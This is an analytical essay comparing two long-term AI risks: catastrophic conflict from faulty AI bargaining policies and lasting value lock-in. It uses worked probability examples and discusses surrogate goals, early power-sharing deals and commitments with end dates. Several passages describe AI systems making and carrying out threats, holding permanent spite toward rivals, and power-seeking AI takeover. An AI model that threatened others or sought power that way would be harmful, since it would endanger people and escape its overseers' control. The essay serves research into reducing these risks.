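If a feature has the same probability *r* of changing every year, it lasts *n* years with probability (1 − *r*)ⁿ. To have an even chance of lasting a million years, it needs an *r* of about 7 in 10 million. Human institutions change much faster. Half of the constitutions that Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton studied had ended by age 18, which implies a rate of nearly 4 per cent a year, more than 50,000 times too high.

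A faulty bargaining policy only has to last until a decisive dispute, so it needs far less stability than value lock-in does. Suppose that dispute is five years away and developers have a 10 per cent chance each year of correcting the fault. The fault has a 59 per cent chance of lasting until the dispute, but less than a 1 in 30,000 chance of lasting a century. If two rival systems each have a fault, and correcting either one would prevent the clash, the chance that both faults last until the dispute is 35 per cent.

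In practice, nobody will know when the decisive dispute is coming. If corrections and decisive disputes both occur at random, at average rates of *c* and *d* per year, the probability that a dispute comes first is *d*/(*c* + *d*). If corrections occur every ten years on average and disputes every five, that probability is 67 per cent. If disputes occur every 50 years instead, it is 17 per cent. A long peace helps only if people use it to look for faults, because if *c* is zero, the dispute always comes first.

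A constant rate of change describes value lock-in poorly, though, because the argument is that AGI could make the rate fall sharply. Suppose there is a 90 per cent chance that an AI-run institution's values would have a 1 in 1,000 chance of changing each year, and a 10 per cent chance that the yearly rate would be only 1 in 100 million. The average rate is about 9 in 10,000, and values that changed at that rate would have essentially no chance of lasting a million years. Yet the overall chance of lasting that long is almost 10 per cent, because the values would almost certainly last if the lower rate proved achievable.

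The short lives of past regimes therefore matter less than whether anyone can build something far more stable. In their Forethought paper, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman are fairly confident that even trillion-year stability has a probability of at least 20 per cent, and their best guess is higher.

### Two chains of conditions

Lasting long enough is only one condition in each argument. The following table lists both chains of conditions. A "failsafe" in the table is something like an agreed substitute for fighting.

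The probabilities below are invented to show how the arithmetic works. Each one applies only if the conditions above it in the same chain hold.

| Condition | If AI is hard to control | If AI is easy to control |
|---|---|---|
| Several powerful AI systems exist, none dominant | 70% | 70% |
| Two of them have a serious dispute | 80% | 80% |
| Their bargaining policies are incompatible | 40% | 40% |
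| Nobody corrects the fault in time | 60% | 30% |
| No failsafe works | 50% | 20% |
| Result: catastrophic bargaining failure | 6.7% | 1.3% |
| AI goals can stay stable for a million years | 20% | 60% |
| Some group has the power to defend its values | 50% | 50% |
| The group wants to entrench them and tries | 40% | 40% |
| Result: lasting value lock-in | 4% | 12% |

The two columns give opposite rankings, although they differ in only three inputs. If AI is hard to control, changing any one of those inputs to its value in the other column reverses the order. Halving the chance that the fault goes uncorrected would lower the bargaining result to 3.4 per cent. Over five years, that would require developers' chance of correcting the fault to be about 21 per cent a year instead of about 10. Better failsafes alone would lower the bargaining result to 2.7 per cent, and more stable goals alone would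 raise value lock-in to 12 per cent.

The column headings are accurate only if these three inputs rise and fall together. Developers who can reliably inspect and steer AI should be better at finding bargaining faults, building failsafes and preserving goals. The connection is imperfect, because the same control would let a developer build a successor that carries out a threat regardless of the consequences.

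The bargaining result counts only catastrophes, while the value result also counts lock-ins that turn out well. If two thirds of value lock-ins were good or harmless, the chance of a bad one would be 1.3 per cent with hard-to-control AI and 4 per cent with easy-to-control AI. The order in each column would stay the same.

Splitting a claim into more steps can make it look less likely, because people tend to avoid extreme probabilities. Three steps at 70 per cent each give 34 per cent, while five give 17 per cent. The bargaining chain has more steps, so it is more exposed to this bias. A chain can also leave out other routes to the same result. For example, if values can stabilise without much deliberate effort, the last condition for value lock-in is sometimes unnecessary.

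Informed people can also disagree widely about the inputs. Joe Carlsmith's report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* divides the path to an AI takeover into six steps. The forecaster Eli Lifland describes several people's results in *My take on What We Owe the Future*. Carlsmith first estimated the risk at 5 per cent by 2070 and later raised it to over 10 per cent. Nate Soares, who reviewed the report, put it above 77 per cent. Lifland's own probabilities for the six steps, for the period to 2100, were 80, 85, 75, 90, 80 and 95 per cent, which multiply to about 35 per cent. That is seven times Carlsmith's first estimate, although none of Lifland's inputs looks extreme.

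### Conditions that depend on each other

Multiplying the inputs is valid only if each one is estimated assuming the earlier conditions hold. In a race to deploy AI, for example, developers would have little time to correct faults or build failsafes. The table gives a 50 per cent chance that no failsafe works if AI is hard to control. Someone who chose this figure without considering the race might have set it too low. If the chance is really 70 per cent in worlds where nobody corrects the fault, the bargaining result would rise from 6.7 to 9.4 per cent.

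The conditions for value lock-in also depend on each other, since the people who gain enormous power may be those most eager to keep it. If 70 per cent of such groups tried to entrench their values instead of 40 per cent, the estimate for value lock-in would rise from 4 to 7 per cent. That alone would make value lock-in slightly more likely than the bargaining failure, but making both changes would reverse the order again. The inputs are too uncertain for a difference of a few percentage points to mean much.

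The risk from repeated disputes also depends on how independent they are. If AI is hard to control, the table implies a 12 per cent chance that any one serious dispute ends in catastrophe. Over ten independent disputes, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 72 per cent. But if the same two systems meet ten times with the same policies, the disputes are far from independent. Systems that get through the first dispute because their policies are compatible will probably get through the other nine, so the total risk could be much closer to 12 per cent.

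Each kind of lock-in also affects how likely the other is. The economist Bryan Caplan has estimated the probability that a totalitarian world government will arise within a thousand years and last for at least another thousand. His estimate falls to 0.1 per cent if the number of independent countries does not decrease during that time, and rises to 25 per cent if it falls to one (quoted in Stephen Clare, *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, 80,000 Hours, 2024).

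Caplan's figures concern countries and one kind of regime, so they cannot directly replace an input in the table. But if he is roughly right, this route to value lock-in is much less likely in a world with many independent powers, and such a world also has the rivals that bargaining lock-in requires. Several independent powers could still lock in values separately, as MacAskill argues, but each would need a way to keep the others out.

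Technology for making binding agreements, such as a joint successor that enforces a treaty, could also make bargaining failure less likely and value lock-in more likely. Finnveden and his co-authors think the difficulty of coordinating is a significantly larger obstacle to stability than the economic cost of maintaining it, so solving the coordination problem might make lock-in much more likely.

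### The case for each ranking

Those who think bargaining lock-in is more plausible than value lock-in can point out that nobody has to want it. A fault in how an AI bargains could survive because developers overlooked it, and one conflict might be enough to cause a catastrophe. Bargaining lock-in also doesn't require AI that stays loyal for millennia or a group with uncontested power, and it could happen before anyone has learned to align AI reliably.

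Goldstein's account of war between AI systems and humans gives this view some support. He points out that AI capabilities are difficult to measure, that people cannot easily interpret AI systems, and that the two sides may analyse the same information differently. His argument does not automatically apply to conflict between AI systems, because they might understand each other better than humans understand them. Systems from different developers could still find each other hard to understand.

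On the other hand, almost everybody has a reason to prevent a bargaining catastrophe, whereas powerful people may pursue value lock-in. DiGiovanni's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* notes that an AI has an incentive to avoid a conflict that leaves all parties worse off, though the usual causes of war could still lead to one. This incentive would encourage developers and AI systems to look for faults and build failsafes, which could lower several probabilities in the bargaining chain at once.

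MacAskill's Forethought essay gives reasons to expect that people in power will try to entrench themselves. Whatever they value, keeping power helps them protect it, and they may think it reckless to risk a takeover by an ideology they hate. If rulers lived much longer, even those who didn't care what happened after their deaths would have a selfish reason to hold on to power.

People have often tried to eliminate rival values. MacAskill mentions the Albigensian Crusade, which Pope Innocent III launched in 1209 against the Cathars, an unorthodox Christian sect in southern France. The crusade killed about 200,000 Cathars, and Catharism had disappeared from Europe by 1350. This is good evidence that some rulers will try to suppress other values, but weaker evidence that they can preserve their own. Although the Catholic Church survived, its teachings have changed since then.

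Early bargaining dispositions are more likely than early values to stay fixed for as long as each claim requires, because the bargaining claim requires only five years. It is less clear whether a catastrophe caused by bad bargaining is more likely than lasting value lock-in. The parties share an interest in avoiding a catastrophe, which makes one less likely, and value lock-in can happen in more ways, including some that people would welcome. Still, someone who expects many rivals to rush to deploy poorly understood AI systems could reasonably consider the bargaining catastrophe more likely.

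### Is bargaining lock-in a special case?

If bargaining lock-in is one kind of value lock-in, it can't be the more likely of the two. Some conflict dispositions are values. If an AI permanently wants its rivals to suffer, its spite is one of its values. Similarly, a person's wish to punish wrongdoers can be both a value and a readiness for conflict. In a pilot survey by Althaus, who studies long-term risks from malevolent and fanatical people, 22 per cent of religious participants at least tentatively agreed that if hell didn't exist, people should create it to punish sinners.

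The argument relies on the rule that if one event cannot happen without another, it cannot be the more likely of the two. For example, snow tomorrow cannot be more likely than snow or rain tomorrow. A powerful AI keeping its spite for a million years is one way for some powerful actor to keep at least one value that long, so the first cannot be more likely than the second.

This argument works only if both claims cover the same features and the same span of time. An AI may be stuck with a commitment or a false belief about a rival, neither of which is a value, while its values remain open to change. Spite is a value, but spite that lasts five years need not last a million.

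Even permanent spite may not amount to global value lock-in, which concerns the values of all powerful actors. If one AI were permanently spiteful but its rivals' values were still changing, values would not be locked in globally.

The special-case argument does work for the still broader claim that some important long-run feature of the world, not necessarily a value, will be locked in. Bargaining failures that permanently settle such a feature are one kind of lock-in, so they cannot be more likely than lock-in in general.

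Even where the argument succeeds, the special case may matter more than its probability suggests. For example, value lock-in might have a 10 per cent chance, with permanent spite making up 0.5 percentage points of that. The spiteful cases would then account for most of the expected harm if they were on average more than 19 times as harmful as the others.

### Published probabilities

Nobody seems to have published a probability for bargaining lock-in or a numerical comparison of its likelihood with that of value lock-in. The closest estimates for value lock-in mostly concern totalitarian regimes, which are only one form it could take.

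Caplan repeated his overall estimate on the economics site Econlib (2008), giving a 5 per cent probability that "a world totalitarian government will emerge during the next one thousand years" and last at least another thousand. If a regime has the same risk of ending each year, it has an even chance of lasting a thousand years when that risk is about 7 in 10,000. For an even chance of lasting a million years, the risk must be a thousand times lower. His estimate therefore allows for much less stable regimes than those discussed in the Forethought paper.

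Clare made what 80,000 Hours calls a "rough back-of-the-envelope calculation" for about the next century. He gave a 25 per cent chance that technology will make entrenchment possible, a 25 per cent chance that a leader or group will try it, and a 5 per cent chance that they will gain a decisive advantage and succeed. Multiplying these gives about 0.3 per cent, or 1 in 330. Clare is very uncertain about all three estimates and says the last is low partly because he expects the rest of the world to resist.

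Althaus doubts that resistance will be so strong, because autocracies often cooperate with each other. He says they control perhaps 20 to 25 per cent of the world economy, and that a coalition of them might keep a similar share of the future if conquest is difficult. He puts the chance that a totalitarian or fanatical regime will control a non-trivial part of the universe and cause astronomical suffering indefinitely at "perhaps even more than 1%". He attributes to Clare an estimate of about 1 in 30,000 for indefinite control of the world. The article now gives 1 in 330, and may have changed since Althaus read it. Even 1 in 330 is lower than Althaus's own figure, partly because a regime can control a non-trivial part of the universe without ruling the world.

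MacAskill's 2025 estimate that the expected variance in the future's value "will reduce by about a third this century" is not a probability of value lock-in, so it cannot be compared with Clare's 0.3 per cent.

Published figures on conflict are even less direct. For *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (2021), Carlier, Clarke and Schuett contacted 135 researchers who worked on AI safety or governance, and 75 replied. The survey asked respondents to assume that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and to divide the probability between five scenarios and "other scenarios". One of the five was a war between humans that AI developments had made worse. The median probability for each of the five was between 10 and 12.5 per cent, and the median for "other scenarios" was 20 per cent.

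This result ranks war about level with the other named scenarios but does not give its overall probability. The survey also did not cover whether AI systems' bargaining policies had caused the war. The respondents disagreed widely, and for every scenario at least one gave a probability of 70 per cent or more. Their median confidence in their answers was 2 on a scale from 0 to 6.

MacAskill came closer to a ranking in an endnote to *What We Owe the Future* (2022), which Lifland quotes. He put the chance of a misaligned AI takeover this century at around 3 per cent and thought most of the risk came from "scenarios where there is a hot or cold war between great powers". Lifland's own estimate was 35 per cent, very little of which depended on such a war. But neither estimated how likely AI systems are to bargain badly.

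The only relevant ranking from CLR's researchers is qualitative. DiGiovanni says that the worst s-risks (risks of suffering on a cosmic scale) seem "much less likely than, e.g., risks of human extinction". He lists conflict between AIs as one of several possible causes, so the ranking covers more than bargaining failures. It also leaves out bargaining failures that would cause less suffering.

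## Should commitments be made early or put off?

People who worry about value lock-in usually recommend putting off commitments, because later generations may understand more. But some agreements are possible only while nobody knows who will come out ahead, so people who worry about bargaining sometimes recommend committing early.

### The long reflection

The best-known proposal for delay is the long reflection, which MacAskill and Ord have both promoted. MacAskill describes it as a stable state of the world in which people are safe from calamity and can debate what a good life is. He says it would be worth spending many centuries on this before taking irreversible steps such as locking in values or settling other stars (2022 book, quoted in Hanson, *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*). If a civilisation could last a million years, a thousand years of reflection would take up 0.1 per cent of that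 time, so it would be worthwhile if it made the remaining years even slightly better.

Stein's review, *What We Owe to the Future, William MacAskill*, summarises the reason for waiting. Our moral insight differs from that of past generations, and future generations will probably have more than we do, so we shouldn't impose our values on them. MacAskill wants to prevent small lock-ins as well as large ones, encourage political experiments, and have people settle moral questions by persuasion, which requires free speech.

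Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026) treats the long reflection as one version of a broader aim. MacAskill uses "viatopia" for an intermediate state from which society can reach a near-best future, whatever that turns out to be. He compares it to a teenager who doesn't know what to do in life but knows a good education will keep their options open. His tentative list of what such a society needs includes keeping many futures possible, but also being able to coordinate to avoid war.

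Reflection may therefore depend on bargains that people make before it starts. If two powers each expect the other to seize control, they have reason to arm themselves before debating ethics. *Long reflection*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, mentions the objection that it may not make sense to divide humanity's future into two stages and give one precedence. An agreement to share power, for example, is hard to place in one stage, since it would both make the world safer and partly settle whose values shape the future.

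MacAskill's proposals for gaining time include large early commitments. In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better*, he suggests the United States could credibly promise to share power and benefits after developing superintelligence, and to respect China's sovereignty. In return, China might let the United States manage the intelligence explosion alone, which would make it easier to slow the explosion down.

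### What developers don't yet know

Torges thinks today's developers are better placed than their more capable successors to agree on how their AI systems will bargain. Developers are unsure what they value, which standard of fairness they prefer, and what any particular agreement would lead to, but they can be much surer that they want to avoid a catastrophic conflict.

For example, suppose two companies can adopt either of two bargaining standards. One standard will give the first company 60 units and the second 40, and the other will do the reverse. If they choose different standards, both get nothing. While neither company knows which standard favours it, each standard is worth 50 units on average to both, so they can pick either one. If the first company becomes 90 per cent sure which standard favours it, that standard is worth 58 to it and the other is worth 42. If the second company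 learns the same thing, the two companies will prefer different standards and have a reason to fight over the choice.

Torges also expects ordinary human biases to help. Most people dislike losses more than they like equal gains, and they do not value a million galaxies a million times as much as one. Human negotiators may therefore care more about avoiding disaster than winning a larger share. He thinks AI systems are less likely to have these biases. Human negotiators also share an evolutionary history and, increasingly, a culture.

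Negotiators may not know what the best available deals look like. Torges quotes Young (1989), who argued that this gives them reason to explore deals that help both sides. Negotiators who already know the limits of what they could get are more likely to try tactics that secure them the largest share.

Torges's argument works best for developers who realise how little they know. A company that is confident its system will be the strongest may prefer to wait, even if its confidence is misplaced. Developers also have to recognise the problem, and many may not until their systems have bargained badly. Torges does not think agreement is assured, especially in a close race, where each developer may commit to a choice before seeing the other's.

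### Sharing before anyone has won

Forethought's March 2026 paper on post-AGI agreements makes a related argument about great powers. Suppose two countries each have an even chance of controlling 100 units of resources, and the loser gets nothing. Each values resources by their square root, so extra units matter less to a country that already has many. The gamble is worth 5 to each on average (half of √100), while a binding agreement to split the resources equally is worth √50, or about 7.1.

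After one country has won, it has no reason to make this agreement. Sharing would reduce the value of its resources from 10 to 7.1, and the loser has nothing to offer in return.

The countries can also gain from a deal when their chances are unequal. If one has probability *p* of winning, it would value a guaranteed 100*p*² units as much as the gamble, and the other would value a guaranteed 100(1 − *p*)² units as much. That leaves a surplus of 200*p*(1 − *p*) units to divide, which is 50 if the odds are even, 42 if one country has a 70 per cent chance, and 18 if it has a 90 per cent chance.

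Waiting reduces this surplus on average. Suppose one country has a 70 per cent chance today, and next year's news is equally likely to change that to 50 or 90 per cent. The expected surplus falls from 42 to 34. Forethought shows the same result in its own model, where countries care about the order of magnitude of their resources. The leading country may gain bargaining power by waiting, but the other country can offer it a larger share to sign now, and both can be better off.

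But the countries have to agree roughly on the odds. If each believes it has a 75 per cent chance of winning, each will insist on at least 56 of the 100 units, and no deal can satisfy both.

The countries also need a way to hold the winner to its commitments when it has the strongest reason to cheat. Forethought's suggestions include having the countries grow at the same pace and retaliate against small violations. This works only if each can see what the other is doing and no single violation is decisive. A country might still develop a decisive technology in secret. Forethought is unsure whether any enforcement method would work but is more hopeful than not.

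A deal can be worth signing even if enforcement is imperfect. In the example, if there is an even chance that whoever wins will be able to ignore the deal, it is still worth about 6 to each country, compared with 5 without it. A one-sided risk is more serious. If one country would always share and the other never would, the country that shares gets only 3.5 on average. It gains from signing only if the chance that its rival would break the deal is below about 59 per cent.

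Forethought also considers bets between individuals on moral questions. Suppose Ava thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a moral theory is correct, and that if it is, resources can do 100 times as much good. Ben values resources equally either way. Each will have 50 units whether or not the theory is correct. Ben can promise Ava all 50 of his units if it is, in return for 6 of hers if it isn't. On average, Ben ends up with slightly more, 50.4 units instead of 50, while the good that Ava can expect to do nearly doubles. An AI they both trust could decide who has won. They have to make the deal before reflection answers the question, since afterwards there would be nothing left to bet on.

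### Why the order matters for surrogate goals

A surrogate goal raises a different question about timing, because the order in which an AI's designers make decisions can affect its demands. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that cares about preventing money from being burned. A rival could then threaten to burn its own money rather than to harm something the agent's owner values.

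Suppose a company gives its AI this goal. In a negotiation, a demand for 60 units succeeds 70 per cent of the time and a demand for 80 succeeds 60 per cent of the time. If the demand fails, the rival burns the money, which the AI dislikes as much as losing 100 units. To the AI, demanding 60 is worth 12 on average (42 from successful demands minus 30 from burned money) and demanding 80 is worth 8 (48 minus 40), so it demands 60. But if the company sets the demand, it can ignore the burned money. Demanding 60 is then worth 42 and demanding 80 is worth 48, so the company chooses 80, and negotiations fail more often.

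DiGiovanni gives a reason to adopt surrogate goals before making other bargaining commitments. If the surrogate goal comes first, the agent setting the demands has a stake in threats against that goal. Otherwise, an agent with no such stake may set higher demands, and a rival that foresees this may refuse to aim its threats at the surrogate goal.

A company that had never considered surrogate goals would still set its demands with the original threats in mind. The problem arises when a company plans to adopt surrogate goals later. DiGiovanni quotes Oesterheld's example of someone who will let an AI manage their resources in twenty years. If they make many decisions differently in the meantime because they expect surrogate goals to protect them, adopting the goals on schedule may be too late.

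The case for committing early is strongest if rivals require an AI to make only the demands it would have made if it had expected them to refuse the arrangement. Otherwise, there may be more time.

Adopting a surrogate goal early need not prevent later moral reflection, because the AI's designers choose a goal they don't otherwise care about. But they may also have to let the AI make bargaining decisions they would have preferred to make themselves. DiGiovanni has not settled which decisions they would need to hand over. The more decisions they hand over, the less their later reflection will influence how the AI bargains.

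### Deals that people misunderstand

Forethought's main worry is that people will regret a deal because they see that they reasoned poorly when they made it, not just because they lost a bet. Someone might sell their claim to future resources because they can't imagine wanting more than they have, then think of many good uses for those resources. If AI does most of the work by then, they may be unable to earn them back. People might also stake resources on moral views that they would abandon after more thought.

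Forethought gives the example of Russia in the 1990s, when the government distributed vouchers that each represented a share of the national wealth. Most people were struggling with hyperinflation and knew little about shares, so they quickly sold their vouchers for trivial sums. A small group of insiders ended up with much of the wealth.

To prevent similar mistakes, Forethought suggests letting people make early deals only if they pass a rigorous test of understanding. Courts could cancel a deal that someone had seriously misjudged, given what that person could have known at the time. The parties could also agree in advance to let a future AI model decide whether their deal was ill-conceived. These mistakes would be hard to distinguish from ordinary regret, and society would have to decide who should judge. Another safeguard would limit deals to who owns resources and leave decisions about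 their use for later.

A simpler safeguard is a cap on how much anyone can commit, such as 10 per cent of their eventual claim on future resources. Forethought suggests this for individuals, but a similar cap might work for countries. In the example with 100 units, suppose the winner gives the loser only 10. Before either country knows who will win, the deal is worth about 6.3 to each, almost two thirds of the gain from an equal split. The loser's first few units matter most, so a small commitment can provide much of the insurance. A small commitment does less to prevent one country from dominating, because the winner still has 90 units.

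Too much caution could also delay the commitments that make safe Pareto improvements possible. This is one reason the Center on Long-Term Risk plans to look for clear errors in AI systems' reasoning and leave their general bargaining behaviour alone.

Although the Center is concerned about timing, it mainly wants developers to preserve the option of safe Pareto improvements, because it expects more disagreement about whether to adopt them actively. MacAskill would recognise this as a case for keeping options open. He and the Center may disagree about a surrogate goal that works only if adopted early, but neither recommends that AIs rush to commit to demands.

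### Commitments with an end date

MacAskill's compromise is to make commitments explicitly temporary. Governments would have to reauthorise major new laws and institutions after, say, twenty years. If AI made society change very quickly, the limit could instead be a set amount of computation. Thomas Jefferson similarly told James Madison that every constitution and law should expire after 19 years.

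One successful precedent is Intelsat, the international project that built the first global satellite communications network. Its members began with interim agreements. Five years later they started negotiating permanent ones, which came into force four years after that. MacAskill thinks the temporary terms helped persuade countries other than the United States to join.

But an end date can remove much of the benefit of sharing power. Suppose the 100 units become available in each of two twenty-year periods. The gamble is then worth 10 in total to each country, and a permanent equal split is worth about 14.1. If the split expires after the first period and the stronger country then takes everything, the agreement is worth about 12.1. If each country also spends half of its first-period share preparing for the next contest, the total falls to 10, the same as the gamble.

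Another option is to agree now on rules that take effect only if a specified event happens later. MacAskill suggests that limits on claiming resources in space could begin once an intelligence explosion has started, or once the space economy reaches 1 per cent of the size of the Earth's. Countries could then agree on terms before they knew who would benefit. They would need a trigger that everybody could observe, because a country that expected to lose from the rules would have reason to deny that the trigger had occurred.

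### What an exit costs in credibility

A power-sharing agreement is nearly worthless if either country can cancel it at will, because the winner will do so. Letting an independent judge cancel a mistaken deal can reduce the agreement's value much less. If the judge wrongly released the winner 20 per cent of the time, the agreement in the original example would be worth about 6.7 to each country, compared with 7.1 for a perfectly binding one.

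Exits are harder to add to demands, because a rival can exploit any exit it can trigger. A fixed expiry date is safer, but the rival might delay the dispute until the demand expires.

Surrogate goals can also lose their value if they are easy to cancel. Suppose an AI gives in to 70 per cent of threats, and a threatener gains 30 units when a threat succeeds but loses 10 when it carries out a threat against the original target. Threatening that target gains it 18 units on average. If there is a 10 per cent chance that the AI will have dropped its surrogate goal and will ignore a threat against the surrogate, the threatener will prefer the surrogate target only if it loses less than about 2.4 units by carrying out that threat. If the chance is 15 per cent, the threatener will prefer the original target even if it loses nothing by attacking the surrogate.

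DiGiovanni suggests making surrogate threats easier to carry out to compensate threateners for this kind of doubt. In the example, this works when the doubt is 10 per cent but not when it is 15 per cent. Designers who want to keep the right to remove a surrogate goal could promise to remove it only between disputes, when nobody is threatening the AI. They would still have to convince a rival that they wouldn't declare a dispute over just as the rival was about to make a threat.
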